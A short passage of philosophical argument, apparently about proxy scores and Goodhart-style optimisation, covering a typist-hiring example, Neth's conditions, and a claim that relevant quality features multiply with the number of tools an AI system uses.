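One objection to the third premise is that an important feature can fall a long way while the overall result improves. The typist hired when r was −0.3 was much less patient than average but still more valuable to the firm. Neth's conditions address this objection because they depend on whether anything outside the score matters too much for a higher score to make up for losing it.

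The more features a score ignores, the more likely at least one of them matters that much. Wang and Huang argue that the number of relevant features grows with the square of the number of tools an AI system can use, because tools can interact in pairs. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 kinds of quality to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. They assume that all of these matter but acknowledge that the count depends on how an analyst divides quality into parts.
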